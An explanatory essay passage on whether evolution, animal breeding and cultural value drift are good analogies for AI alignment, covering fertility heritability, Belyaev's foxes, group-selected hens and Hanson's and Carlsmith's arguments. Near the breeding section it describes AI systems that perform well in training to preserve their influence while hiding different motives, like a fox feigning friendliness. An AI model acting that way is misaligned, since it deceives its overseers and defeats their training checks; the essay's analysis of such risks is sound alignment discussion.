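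The study cannot show that any particular couple would have gained fitness from another child. Couples who chose six children may have been healthier, or had more help from relatives, than couples who chose two. The study also covers only one region of a country with an unusually strong welfare state, which makes large families easier to support. Still, the theory that smaller families leave more descendants in the long run requires the number of descendants to stop rising with family size at some point, and the study found no such point over four generations.

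### Whether selection will raise birth rates again

If people with more children leave more descendants, and differences in family size are partly genetic, selection should gradually raise fertility. Collins and Page (2018) calculated how fast in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They used a heritability of 0.3, meaning that genetic differences account for 30% of the variation in fertility. Most estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

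Their calculation depends on the fact that most children grow up in larger-than-average families. Three couples with one, two and three children have two on average. But of their six children, three live in the family of three, so the average child lives in a family of 2.33. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. Under that assumption, the average child always comes from a family with exactly one child more than the average for all couples. Fertility in the next generation rises by heritability times this difference:

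increase per generation = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per woman

A country at 1.8 births per woman would therefore return to 2.1 in one thirty-year generation. Including this effect raised the median projection for Europe at the end of the century from 1.83 to 2.46 births per woman, and the projected world population in 2100 from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. The speed of the increase depends heavily on heritability. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a heritability estimate of about 0.15, which would halve the speed.

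Twin studies suggest why selection might only now be acting on the wish for children. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate heritability by comparing how similar each kind of pair is. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of fertility was close to zero before birth rates began to fall and rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline. When women could not easily limit births, one who wanted two children may have had about as many as one who wanted eight. Once they could, the number of children they wanted affected how many they had, and selection could act on that preference.

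Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled a similar process in which people inherit preferences from their parents and copy lifestyles from others. In a population where everyone has a large family, many people might prefer a small one but have no example to follow. When an example appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. People who still prefer large families then make up a growing share of each generation, and births recover. But the recovery can fail if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, because each one attracts some people who had resisted the earlier ones.

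Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed that a recovery can fail even without new lifestyles. In their example, women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average, and women of a low-fertility type have 0.33. Four-fifths of the daughters of high-fertility women are also high-fertility, and a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women switch to the high-fertility type. A thousand high-fertility women have 1,200 daughters, but only 960 of them are high-fertility. Too few daughters of low-fertility women switch to make up the loss, and the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

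In that example, a slightly higher retention rate would make the population grow: 82% of the daughters staying, instead of 80%, would be enough. The retention rate might also rise over time, because families whose children tend to stay would leave more descendants. Arenberg and colleagues also rely on evidence that high-fertility groups are themselves having fewer children. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all sixteen groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than non-religious women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s.

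Fertility has so far shown no sign of a quick recovery. Collins and Page projected that world fertility would be 2.21 at the end of this century, but it had already fallen to 2.25 by 2024. They had warned that new cultural or environmental changes could delay the rise. In a comment on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, one of them acknowledged that it is a fair question whether fertility will return above replacement at all. Selection for larger families is probably under way, but it takes generations to have a large effect, while birth rates have repeatedly fallen a long way within a single generation.

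### Whether humans count as a success or a failure

In 2022 Soares introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's abilities begin to work across many new domains but its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its designers intended, does not carry over. He drew the idea partly from human history. Early humans could not reason about fitness. Their descendants could reason about almost anything, including genes, and used this ability to build rockets and cure diseases, but they did not start choosing meals and partners by calculating how many descendants would result. "Instead, they invent condoms," he wrote. Yudkowsky added that the break between human behaviour and fitness came long after the invention of farming, during a burst of new technology that was very fast compared with natural selection.

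Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. If so, people knew about contraception for a very long time without births falling below replacement. Schooling, wages, low child mortality and changing values must have caused much of the later decline, and these too come from human abilities applied in new domains. Soares's claim therefore still holds, but condoms are a poor example of it.

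Cannell's main objection is that Soares criticises a detail of the design and ignores the outcome. If success is measured by how many copies exist of the genes that define a species, humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than ten thousand to one. Cannell concludes that evolution solved its alignment problem, since a huge jump in ability led to a huge gain in what evolution selects for. If such jumps usually ended badly, he argues, archaeologists should find the ruins of other intelligent species that became too clever to reproduce. He also thinks that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with bloodlines, do want descendants for their own sake, and that their genes would spread if the other drives failed too often. Collins and Page modelled this process.

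The absence of ruins from earlier intelligent species is weak evidence that high intelligence does not lead to extinction. No other species on Earth has become highly intelligent, so humans are the only case, and nobody would be here to judge it if humans had already died out.

Forum commenters objected to using population size as the score, because selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the population, and this can happen while the population shrinks. A gene could give its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species while each copy slightly reduced everyone's offspring. It would spread until every animal carried it, even if the species then died out. One commenter proposed testing instead whether people do as much to spread their genes as their opportunities allow, and concluded that they obviously don't. For example, very few men try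 to father large numbers of children by donating sperm. When a Dutch court in 2023 ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating, most people found the case disturbing rather than enviable.

Cannell replied that the exact definition of the score does not matter to his argument, as long as humans are not a failure by it. He is concerned about an AI that brings its makers' score to zero, and nothing like that has happened to human genes. He is right on this narrower point so far. But population size is a poor measure of how well human preferences serve reproduction today. World population grew from about one billion in 1800 to 8.2 billion in 2024 largely because far fewer children died, even as births per woman fell in much of the world. It is still growing mainly because past growth left many people of childbearing age. The population can therefore keep growing for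 decades after human preferences stop producing enough births to sustain it.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, rejects the premise that evolution had a single goal from which humans could depart. On his view, fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait, and selection acts on particular traits in particular environments, so it may favour opposite traits at different times. Bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote do well among vulnerable neighbours, but once the neighbours are immune, making the toxin wastes energy and selection favours bacteria that do not make it. Selection likewise gave humans a mixture of drives, including a direct wish for children. Sotala thinks those drives have mostly persisted, so that a Babylonian could understand why people would want to cure a disease or race each other to the Moon. He grants that falling birth rates may be a larger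 shift, but he gives more weight to most people still wanting children, and notes that the fall is recent and may not last.

A forum commenter accepted most of this but denied that it helps. The commenter argued that some drives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, barely constrain how people satisfy them. When circumstances change, the same drive can lead to actions that nobody has taken before, as when an old hatred of disease led to the eradication of smallpox, so the persistence of a drive does not guarantee familiar consequences. Sotala answered that people would generally be happy with a machine whose values carried over in this way, since our ancestors would have recognised and welcomed the end of smallpox. He accepts that behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in a new environment, and objects only to the claim that human history shows that a catastrophic shift is the default.

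Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different standards.

| Standard | Evidence | Verdict on modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit aim | Hardly anyone tries to maximise copies of their genes | Failure, but the same was true of our ancestors |
| Current numbers | 8.2 billion people | Great success so far |
| Numbers attainable | In the Swedish study fitness rose with each extra child, yet people had 1.7 on average | Large shortfall |
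| Survival of the selected drives | People still want sex, status and, in most cases, children | Mostly intact |

The first standard cannot detect drift, because humans would have failed it in any environment. It does show that selection for an outcome need not produce a mind that aims at that outcome, which was part of Soares's point. The number attainable is the most useful standard for measuring drift, since it compares what people's preferences lead to with what their circumstances allow. Foragers also had fewer births than was physically possible, but many of their children died, and more births would often have put the existing children at risk. The shortfall has grown because the options changed, and a modern couple with two healthy children could usually raise several more.

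Sotala's evidence that the drives survive is compatible with this. The student who looked for easy courses still wanted high marks, too. The Swedes studied by Goodman and colleagues were quite successful in pursuing status for their families, but their fitness fell at the same time. The history of birth rates therefore supports the modest claim that Sotala accepts. It doesn't show that drift must end in catastrophe, and most people who chose smaller families would say they benefited.

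Cannell's standard could still count against his view, but only after a very long time. At 1.5 births per woman, a population shrinks by nearly a third each generation. At that rate, 8.2 billion humans would take about thirty generations, or some 900 years, to become as rare as chimpanzees, which number perhaps 200,000. Over that time, selection could favour people who want more children.

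## Selective breeding of animals

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine training, because developers can deliberately shape what they train and change the training when they dislike the result. Natural selection had no aim, so nothing corrected it when people began to have sex without having children. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy and suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

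Christiano imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He expects that they would quite likely be so across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, the programme might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. Christiano also argues that an AI system does not have to carry its preferences from low to high intelligence in one leap, because developers can keep training it as its abilities grow.

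Breeders have changed the dispositions of foxes, hens and meat chickens and recorded the results.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, in Siberia. He wanted to know whether selecting for tameness alone would produce the floppy ears and patchy coats common in domestic animals. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month until a pup was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Foxes that fled or bit received the lowest score, and foxes that whined and wagged their tails received the highest. In later years, the staff let only about 5% of males and 20% of females breed. They did not train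 the foxes and kept contact with people brief, so that any change would come from genes.

In the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs, so the researchers added a new top class, the "domesticated elite". These pups made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the share at 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

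The rule that Collins and Page used for human fertility, heritability times the margin by which the parents exceed the average, also predicts how fast tameness should change. Trut puts the genetic share of the variation in the foxes' defensive response at about 35%. In a normal distribution, the top 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females average 1.40, so the parents exceed it by 1.73:

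change per generation = 0.35 × 1.73 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

The recorded shares of elite pups suggest that progress slowed. If the standard for elite pups stayed the same, the rise from 2% to 18% corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations per generation, and the rise from 18% to 35% to only about 0.05. Selection may have used up some of the genetic variation, and the researchers also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding. Even so, Trut reports that the least tame foxes in the selected population were tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes. Breeders can apparently push a disposition beyond its usual range while checking the result in every generation.

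Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) disputed much of what people had concluded from the experiment in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. The foxes descended from animals that farmers in eastern Canada had bred since the late nineteenth century, and a 1922 photograph shows a Canadian fur farmer holding a tame-looking fox. White patches and floppy ears also occurred on the Canadian farms, so selection that began in 1959 cannot have created them. White patches were still more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones, at 12% against 1%, but Lord and colleagues note that chance can cause large genetic differences between such small populations. They also found no evidence that the tamer foxes within the selected population were more likely to have the patches.

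Skull measurements support part of the critique. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found, in small samples, that wild foxes differed more from both the tame and the unselected farm foxes than those two groups differed from each other. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accepted some of the critique's points about the foxes' origins but considered its criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait domesticated animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of the definition.

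This dispute mostly concerns ears, coats and skulls. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes behave differently for genetic reasons, and call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics. Their critique matters for learned preferences because it suggests that Belyaev strengthened a friendliness that some foxes already had. Trut disputed the critique, but acknowledged that a minority of the fur-farm foxes, less than 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive, as Science News reported in *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. Selection can work on a minority of that size. Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, but few bred in captivity and he gave up.

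### Hens that harm their cage-mates

A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. But hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death, so a hen's genes also affect how many eggs her neighbours lay. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* calls this the associative effect of her genes, as opposed to their direct effect on her own performance.

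Suppose each hen in a cage of nine peaceful hens lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 10 more because she takes food from the others, but she causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 3 fewer.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs per aggressive hen | Eggs per peaceful hen | Cage average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 210 | 197 | 198.4 |
| 5 | 198 | 185 | 192.2 |
| 9 | 186 | – | 186 |

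In every mixed cage, the aggressive hens lay 13 more eggs than the peaceful ones, so a breeder who picks the best layers will pick aggressive hens. As aggressive hens spread, output falls from 200 eggs per hen to 186. A breeder who picks the best cage instead will favour peaceful hens. Testing each hen alone would not solve the problem, because the records would not show the harm she does to other hens. *The Impact of Probiotic Bacillus subtilis on Injurious Behavior in Laying Hens* reports that selection for production increases aggression in real chickens.

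In 1982, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began housing the daughters of each White Leghorn cock together and keeping or rejecting them as a group. Since relatives share genes, such cages differ more from each other than cages of unrelated hens, which makes the selection more effective. Muir (1996) reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen originally placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since average survival rose from 169 to 348 days while the daily laying rate rose only from 52% to 68%.

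Unselected hens in single cages had a mortality of 9.1%, about the same as selected hens housed together. Muir inferred that group selection may have removed the need to trim hens' beaks, which farmers often do to limit injuries. The comparison does not rule out that better management over the years contributed to the improvement.

Individual selection can even fail to change the trait the breeder scores. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an experiment that selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selecting whole groups changed population size in both directions, but selecting individuals did not, even though the groups consisted of randomly chosen beetles. In thale cress, leaf area likewise responded to selection between groups but not between individuals.

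Muir's success also depended on selecting hens in the kind of housing where they would live. The European Union banned barren battery cages in 2012, and many hens now live in loose flocks of thousands. A hen that is peaceful among eight sisters may behave differently in such a flock, so breeders have to test behaviour in large flocks separately.

### Hunger in the parents of meat chickens

Breeders of meat chickens have selected mainly for fast growth. Birds that eat more tend to grow faster, so this selection also favoured a larger appetite. Farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at around six weeks, before overeating has done all its damage. But the chickens' parents have much the same appetite and must stay healthy and fertile for more than a year. If they can eat as much as they like, they become obese and often lame, many die early, and the hens lay fewer usable eggs. Farmers therefore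 ration their food, which leaves the birds chronically hungry. Poultry researchers call this dilemma the broiler breeder paradox.

Breeders selected chickens for growth over a few weeks and unintentionally increased their appetite, which is harmful in a bird that lives for a year. The problem is easy to see, and researchers have studied it for decades. One partial remedy is a dwarfing gene that keeps the mothers small while their chicks still grow quickly. These mothers need less feed rationing, but most large producers use standard hens. The selection achieved the breeders' target of cheap meat, but the parent birds suffer much of the harm. Breeders' ability to correct a side effect does not help when the correction costs money and the harm falls on others.

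### What breeders can correct and what they cannot test

Muir could see that hens were dying, judge this unacceptable, and select on a different score. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Natural selection cannot respond to an outcome in this way. One forum commenter compared natural selection to training a machine without trying to prevent catastrophic failures in new situations. The human record may therefore show that such failures can happen, but it is little evidence of how hard they are to prevent.

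Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a direct reply to the breeding comparison, although Yudkowsky praised Christiano's post as a whole. A member of staff at their institute replied in a personal capacity that selection controls only the traits somebody monitors. Tigers, for example, are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, and the developers of an AI system may be similarly blind to some of its traits. The staff member added that a dog breeder starts with a familiar animal whose offspring vary in fairly predictable ways, whereas AI systems are much stranger and less constrained.

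The hens and meat chickens support the point about monitoring, since aggression spread in the hens and excessive appetite in the meat chickens while breeders scored other traits. But Muir reduced the deaths without scoring each hen's aggression, because he chose a measure that aggression lowered. A critic of the reply noted that developers have far more control than breeders because they can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English.

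The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* defends Christiano's comparison and makes a similar case for machine training. Breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. The post presents dogs as a fairly reassuring example, because many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. It also considers dogs with superhuman intelligence, which might replace humans with owners that love them and play with them more than any human could. As long as humans are the only owners available, a dog that cares about humans and a dog that wants a good owner behave in much the same way. The post responds that breeders would have time to improve the dogs' goals as their intelligence increased.

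No breeding programme has tested how animals' preferences change when they gain unfamiliar options, because the animals never gain them. Trut's foxes come closest to such a test. Several escaped from the farm for days, and all eventually returned, but Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild, so they may have come back for food rather than company. Pups also snarled at each other as they competed for a handler's attention. The test rewarded foxes for seeking contact with people, but could not show whether they would care about a person who had nothing to give them.

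Breeding for one trait leaves many other drives in place. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment in which researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of humans. The birds became calmer and explored less, but they were still as motivated to perch and dust-bathe, which is harmless in a bird that can do little else.

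The foxes, hens and chickens in these programmes also never knew what they were being selected for, though their breeders did. A fox that knew friendliness decided which foxes would breed, and wanted descendants, could wag its tail at people it hated, and the test would no longer distinguish it from a friendly one. Christiano accepts that AI systems could do something similar. Above some level of ability, he writes, systems with very different motivations would all do well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. His hypothetical programme therefore needs breeders who can recognise such behaviour, which is presumably why he puts the smartest friendly humans in charge.

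## Changes in human values across generations

Human societies pass dispositions from one generation to the next, but nobody oversees the result the way a breeder can, by changing what she selects for when she sees hens dying. In some Fijian villages, pregnant women avoid shark, moray eel and several other fish. Joseph and Natalie Henrich reported in 2010 that these species are the most likely to carry a dangerous toxin, and that the taboos cut a pregnant woman's risk of fish poisoning by about 30%. Some of the women said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin, but that is not why the taboo works. They had learned the taboos from mothers, aunts and older women with a reputation for wisdom.

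Researchers who study cultural evolution think people acquire many of their values by copying others. Children copy their parents, then their friends, and later whoever is most respected. They often can't tell which habits matter, so someone who admires a good hunter may copy his prayers and haircut as well as his arrows. Useful habits can still spread, because groups that have them tend to grow, win wars, attract newcomers and be imitated. A value such as thrift or obedience can therefore be a proxy for a group's survival even if nobody holds it for that reason.

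### Selection between cultures and change in transmission

A value can decline even while selection favours it, because people copy imperfectly. In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that separates selection from change in transmission:

change in average value = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is how widely a culture holds some value, *w* is the culture's growth relative to the average, and Δ*z* is the change in *z* within the culture over one generation. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection, and is positive if cultures that hold the value more widely grow faster. E(*w* × Δ*z*) is the average change within cultures, weighted by *w*.

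The derivation starts from the average in the new generation, which is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) because each culture now counts in proportion to its growth. Subtracting the old average leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Relative growth has a mean of 1, so E(*wz*) − E(*z*) equals E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the covariance of *w* and *z*. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) points out that the result follows from definitions alone. The equation predicts nothing by itself, but it gives a general definition of selection.

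Suppose two villages each have 100 households. In one, 80% store grain for bad years, and in the other 40% do, so the average is 60%. After a famine, the thrifty village grows to 120 households and the other shrinks to 80. Each village differs from the average by 0.2 in both thrift and growth, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and selection raises the average by 4 percentage points. But storing grain is tedious, and some children of thrifty parents give it up. If this lowers the share by 3 points in both villages, the average rises by only 1 point, to 61%. The table changes one condition at a time and gives the results in percentage points.

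| Situation | Selection | Change in transmission | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original villages | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Milder famine (110 and 90 households afterwards) | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| More similar villages (65% and 55% store grain) | +0.25 | −3 | −2.75 |
| Children give up thrift more often | +4 | −10 | −6 |

Selection weakens most when the villages become similar. It is proportional to the variance between them, so if the gap shrinks to a quarter of its original size, selection falls to a sixteenth, provided thrift affects growth as strongly as before.

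Variety also matters for norms that help a group but harm the individuals who follow them. According to *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science*, selection between groups can spread such a norm if the ratio of its harm to its benefit is smaller than the ratio of variation between groups to variation between individuals. In 2009 Adrian Bell and colleagues estimated from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities, that about 8% of the variation in answers lay between neighbouring countries. The figure for genetic variation was about half a percent. Selection between groups therefore has more cultural variation than genetic variation to act on.

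Random changes also cancel out across many cultures. If each culture's support for a norm shifts at random by about 10 points per generation, the average across 100,000 independent cultures shifts by only about 0.03 points (10 divided by the square root of 100,000). The shift is about 0.7 points with 200 cultures and the full 10 with one.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated a case where copying errors outweigh selection. Each of the 20 generations had 1,000 singers, who each learned from five singers in the previous generation. Elaborate singers attracted more learners, but the learners forgot some details and filled the gaps with something more predictable, so songs became simpler even though selection favoured elaborate ones. The decline looked almost identical in a simulation where simple songs attracted more learners and the learners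 copied them accurately on average. Someone who saw only the trend could not have told which process had caused it, and the same problem affects any attempt to explain a trend in values.

Imperfect copying does not always lead to decline. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich modelled people who try to copy the most skilled member of their group. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better, and the best learner in a large group is usually better than the best in a small one:

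average change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

In this equation, α is the typical shortfall, β is the spread of results and *N* is the number of learners. If α is seven times β, skill grows only in groups of more than about 620 people. A large, connected population therefore favours technical progress, as long as people can recognise who is best. It is easier to recognise the best canoe maker than the best norms about marriage, because the effects of those norms may take generations to appear.

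### Hanson's argument that selection has weakened

Robin Hanson accepts that technology and business practices are improving quickly, but *Our Big Oops* argues that the problem is norms that individuals cannot easily change alone. Hanson says that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. Their surroundings changed slowly, and war, famine and disease often eliminated those whose habits served them badly. These cultures merged first into a few hundred national ones, and then into what he calls a single world monoculture of elites. He argues that cultures now hardly ever die because of peace and wealth, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years and societies admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

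Hanson expects some norms to drift at random and others to change predictably. He suggests that farming cultures trained people out of habits that had suited foragers, and that those habits return when the pressure eases. His examples include more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility. Nettle similarly describes evolved dispositions drawing culture towards practices that usually served genetic fitness in the past, with the benefit that people resist norms that would greatly reduce that fitness. Whether this still helps depends on how much present conditions resemble past ones.

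In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that people increasingly inherit abstract values, which they have to infer from examples, and that this causes more copying errors. The errors might cancel out if everyone learned from different examples, but many people learn from the same films, songs and famous historical events.

Falling birth rates are Hanson's strongest evidence that some norms have become maladaptive, meaning they reduce a culture's chances of lasting. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, regulation, and spending on schools and medicine, all of which have other plausible causes. The fitness of most values is also hard to measure. Nettle points out that adults discuss morals and politics throughout their lives and repeatedly change each other's minds, so there is no clear line between cultural parents and offspring. This makes the covariance in Price's equation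 hard to calculate for the values that concern Hanson most.

Hanson expects that, if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will shrink and religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, will take over within a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America. If they kept doubling every twenty years, and enough of their children stayed, they would number eight billion in just under 290 years. Hanson thinks they too would then become rich and peaceful, and their values would start to drift. He sees no attractive remedy. More war, poverty and disease would strengthen selection but do obvious harm, and dividing the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation.

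In September 2026 Hanson compared this process with the fear that AI systems will come to want people dead. As he understands it, the fear arises because most minds spread their values across many parts instead of keeping them in a separate, unchanging place, so the values change when those parts change. He argues that human minds work the same way. When he asked people who fear AI why they don't also fear their own descendants, most said that human DNA, which changes very slowly, keeps people kind. Hanson answered that culture determines most of the values we admire in others, and gave the Aztecs as an example of people whose values now seem alien.

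The comparison shows that having human genes does not guarantee familiar values, but not that human values can change as much or as quickly as an AI system's. Affection for one's own children appears in nearly every known culture, including the Aztecs', and Hanson thinks that evolution strongly discourages hostility between ancestors and descendants. One commenter who feared both AI and cultural drift considered AI more urgent, because it might disempower people long before ordinary cultural drift could. Hanson nevertheless opposes regulating AI because he expects poor governance to do too much harm.

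### Evidence from surveys

If Hanson is right, norms should be changing quickly and cultures becoming more alike. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether national values are converging. They used World Values Survey data from about 406,000 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated the average answer in every country and measured how widely these averages varied.

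Country averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Much of the divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant while average attitudes in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

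The Australian figures support Hanson's claim that norms can change a long way within a lifetime. The growing differences between countries count against his claim of a single world culture, at least for ordinary citizens. Hanson can reply that he means elites, whom these surveys do not separate from other citizens, and that most of the old peasant cultures had disappeared long before 1981. Neighbouring countries also became more alike, so the world may have fewer independent cultures than countries. The divergence also slowed in the 33 countries with data for all three decades, where values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s but did not become significantly more so in the 2010s.

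Countries can also diverge on some norms while moving in the same direction on others. Birth rates fell in both Australia and Pakistan over this period, although the two countries moved apart on obedience and divorce. Norms about family size may spread more easily than norms about tolerance, or having children may depend more on schooling and costs than on the values in the survey. The survey data cannot be used to determine whether these changes are maladaptive, because they do not measure which values help a culture last.

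Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries. Researchers who later sorted Americans into clusters with similar political views found that polarisation increased between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the clusters moved apart between 2008 and 2020. Growing disagreement provides variety for selection only if groups pass on their views and live differently because of them. The Amish do both, but two neighbours who vote for different parties may live in almost the same way.

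### Moral learning or drift

Many people who approve of recent moral change think it came from learning, and that better arguments and new experiences led people to give up slavery and accept religious toleration. Price's equation does not distinguish learning from drift, since both are changes in transmission. For example, a child who stops storing grain out of laziness and one who stops because the grain always rots have the same effect on the population's average tendency to store grain.

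Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, writes that changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". He argues that for many recent changes in moral views, nobody can point to arguments that caused the change and would also have persuaded our ancestors.

Some historical cases partly answer his challenge. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, but what he read and wrote for the essay convinced him that slavery was wrong, and he became a leading campaigner against the British slave trade, which Parliament abolished in 1807. At about the same time, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men does no harm and should not be a crime. He never published it, and it first appeared in full in 1978, so it cannot have caused the change in attitudes before then.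 But the essay shows that someone could reason his way to a later moral view almost two centuries early, which would be a strange coincidence if moral views changed only at random.

Experiments suggest that argument has a real but modest effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues assigned more than a thousand students in California to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. In the dining card records available for some of the students, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

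Such changes of mind may be uncommon. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined American surveys that questioned the same people several times. On most topics, adults' answers fluctuated around a stable position, which suggests that society changes largely because younger people with different views replace older ones. However, many adults did lastingly change their minds about gay rights. The findings support Hanson on most topics, though young people might also form their views partly through argument and experience.

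His challenge is also very demanding, because a good argument may persuade only people with the relevant experience. Someone in 1600 could reasonably have feared that religious toleration would lead to civil war. The peaceful coexistence of several faiths in one country was strong evidence against that fear, but that evidence was not yet widely available. Still, simple learning does not easily explain the survey results. People in most countries can read the same arguments, yet national averages have moved apart most on questions of personal freedom. Either the arguments have limited force, or people's circumstances strongly affect how they respond to them.

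Some of Hanson's readers reply that weaker selection is welcome, because selection between cultures often rewarded conquest and cruelty. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a reason to keep a culture viable, but it doesn't follow that faster growth is always better.

### People with much greater power

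Greater wealth gives people new options, but it has not always made their values more alike. Between 2000 and about 2020, output per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong, but the gap between them in acceptance of homosexuality grew by half. Hong Kong's return to Chinese rule in 1997 may have contributed. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a far larger increase in options, in which one person gains control of the entire future. He asks whether other people would like the result any better than one produced by a badly designed machine.

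Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, meaning that a future missing even one important part of it might be worthless. For example, a powerful agent that valued happiness but did not mind boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. Carlsmith explains this as an extremal Goodhart effect, in which the best option by one set of values may be no better than a random one by another. The same reasoning applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat the best experience forever, and if they still held that view on reflection, they would also ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standard.

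Even people with very similar moral views could diverge. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. They would probably agree about funding a hospital. But given control over all life, the classical utilitarian might fill the galaxies with happy beings, while the negative utilitarian might prefer them empty. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison to train lines that share a track through the city and then end in different suburbs.

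According to Carlsmith, nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would agree on values if they thought long enough. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI system's false beliefs but does not correct its values in the same way, and this seems also to apply to people. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would imply that each person should trust nobody else with great power, or even themselves after a moving book or a love affair.

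Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with such power than a machine that turned everything into paperclips, and that the premises need more careful examination. If human differences are less dangerous than the argument implies, small errors in an AI system's values might be too. He also points out that people have never needed identical values to live together, partly because laws and rivals limit what anyone can do. But dividing power between several agents protects the weak only if someone with enough power cares about them.

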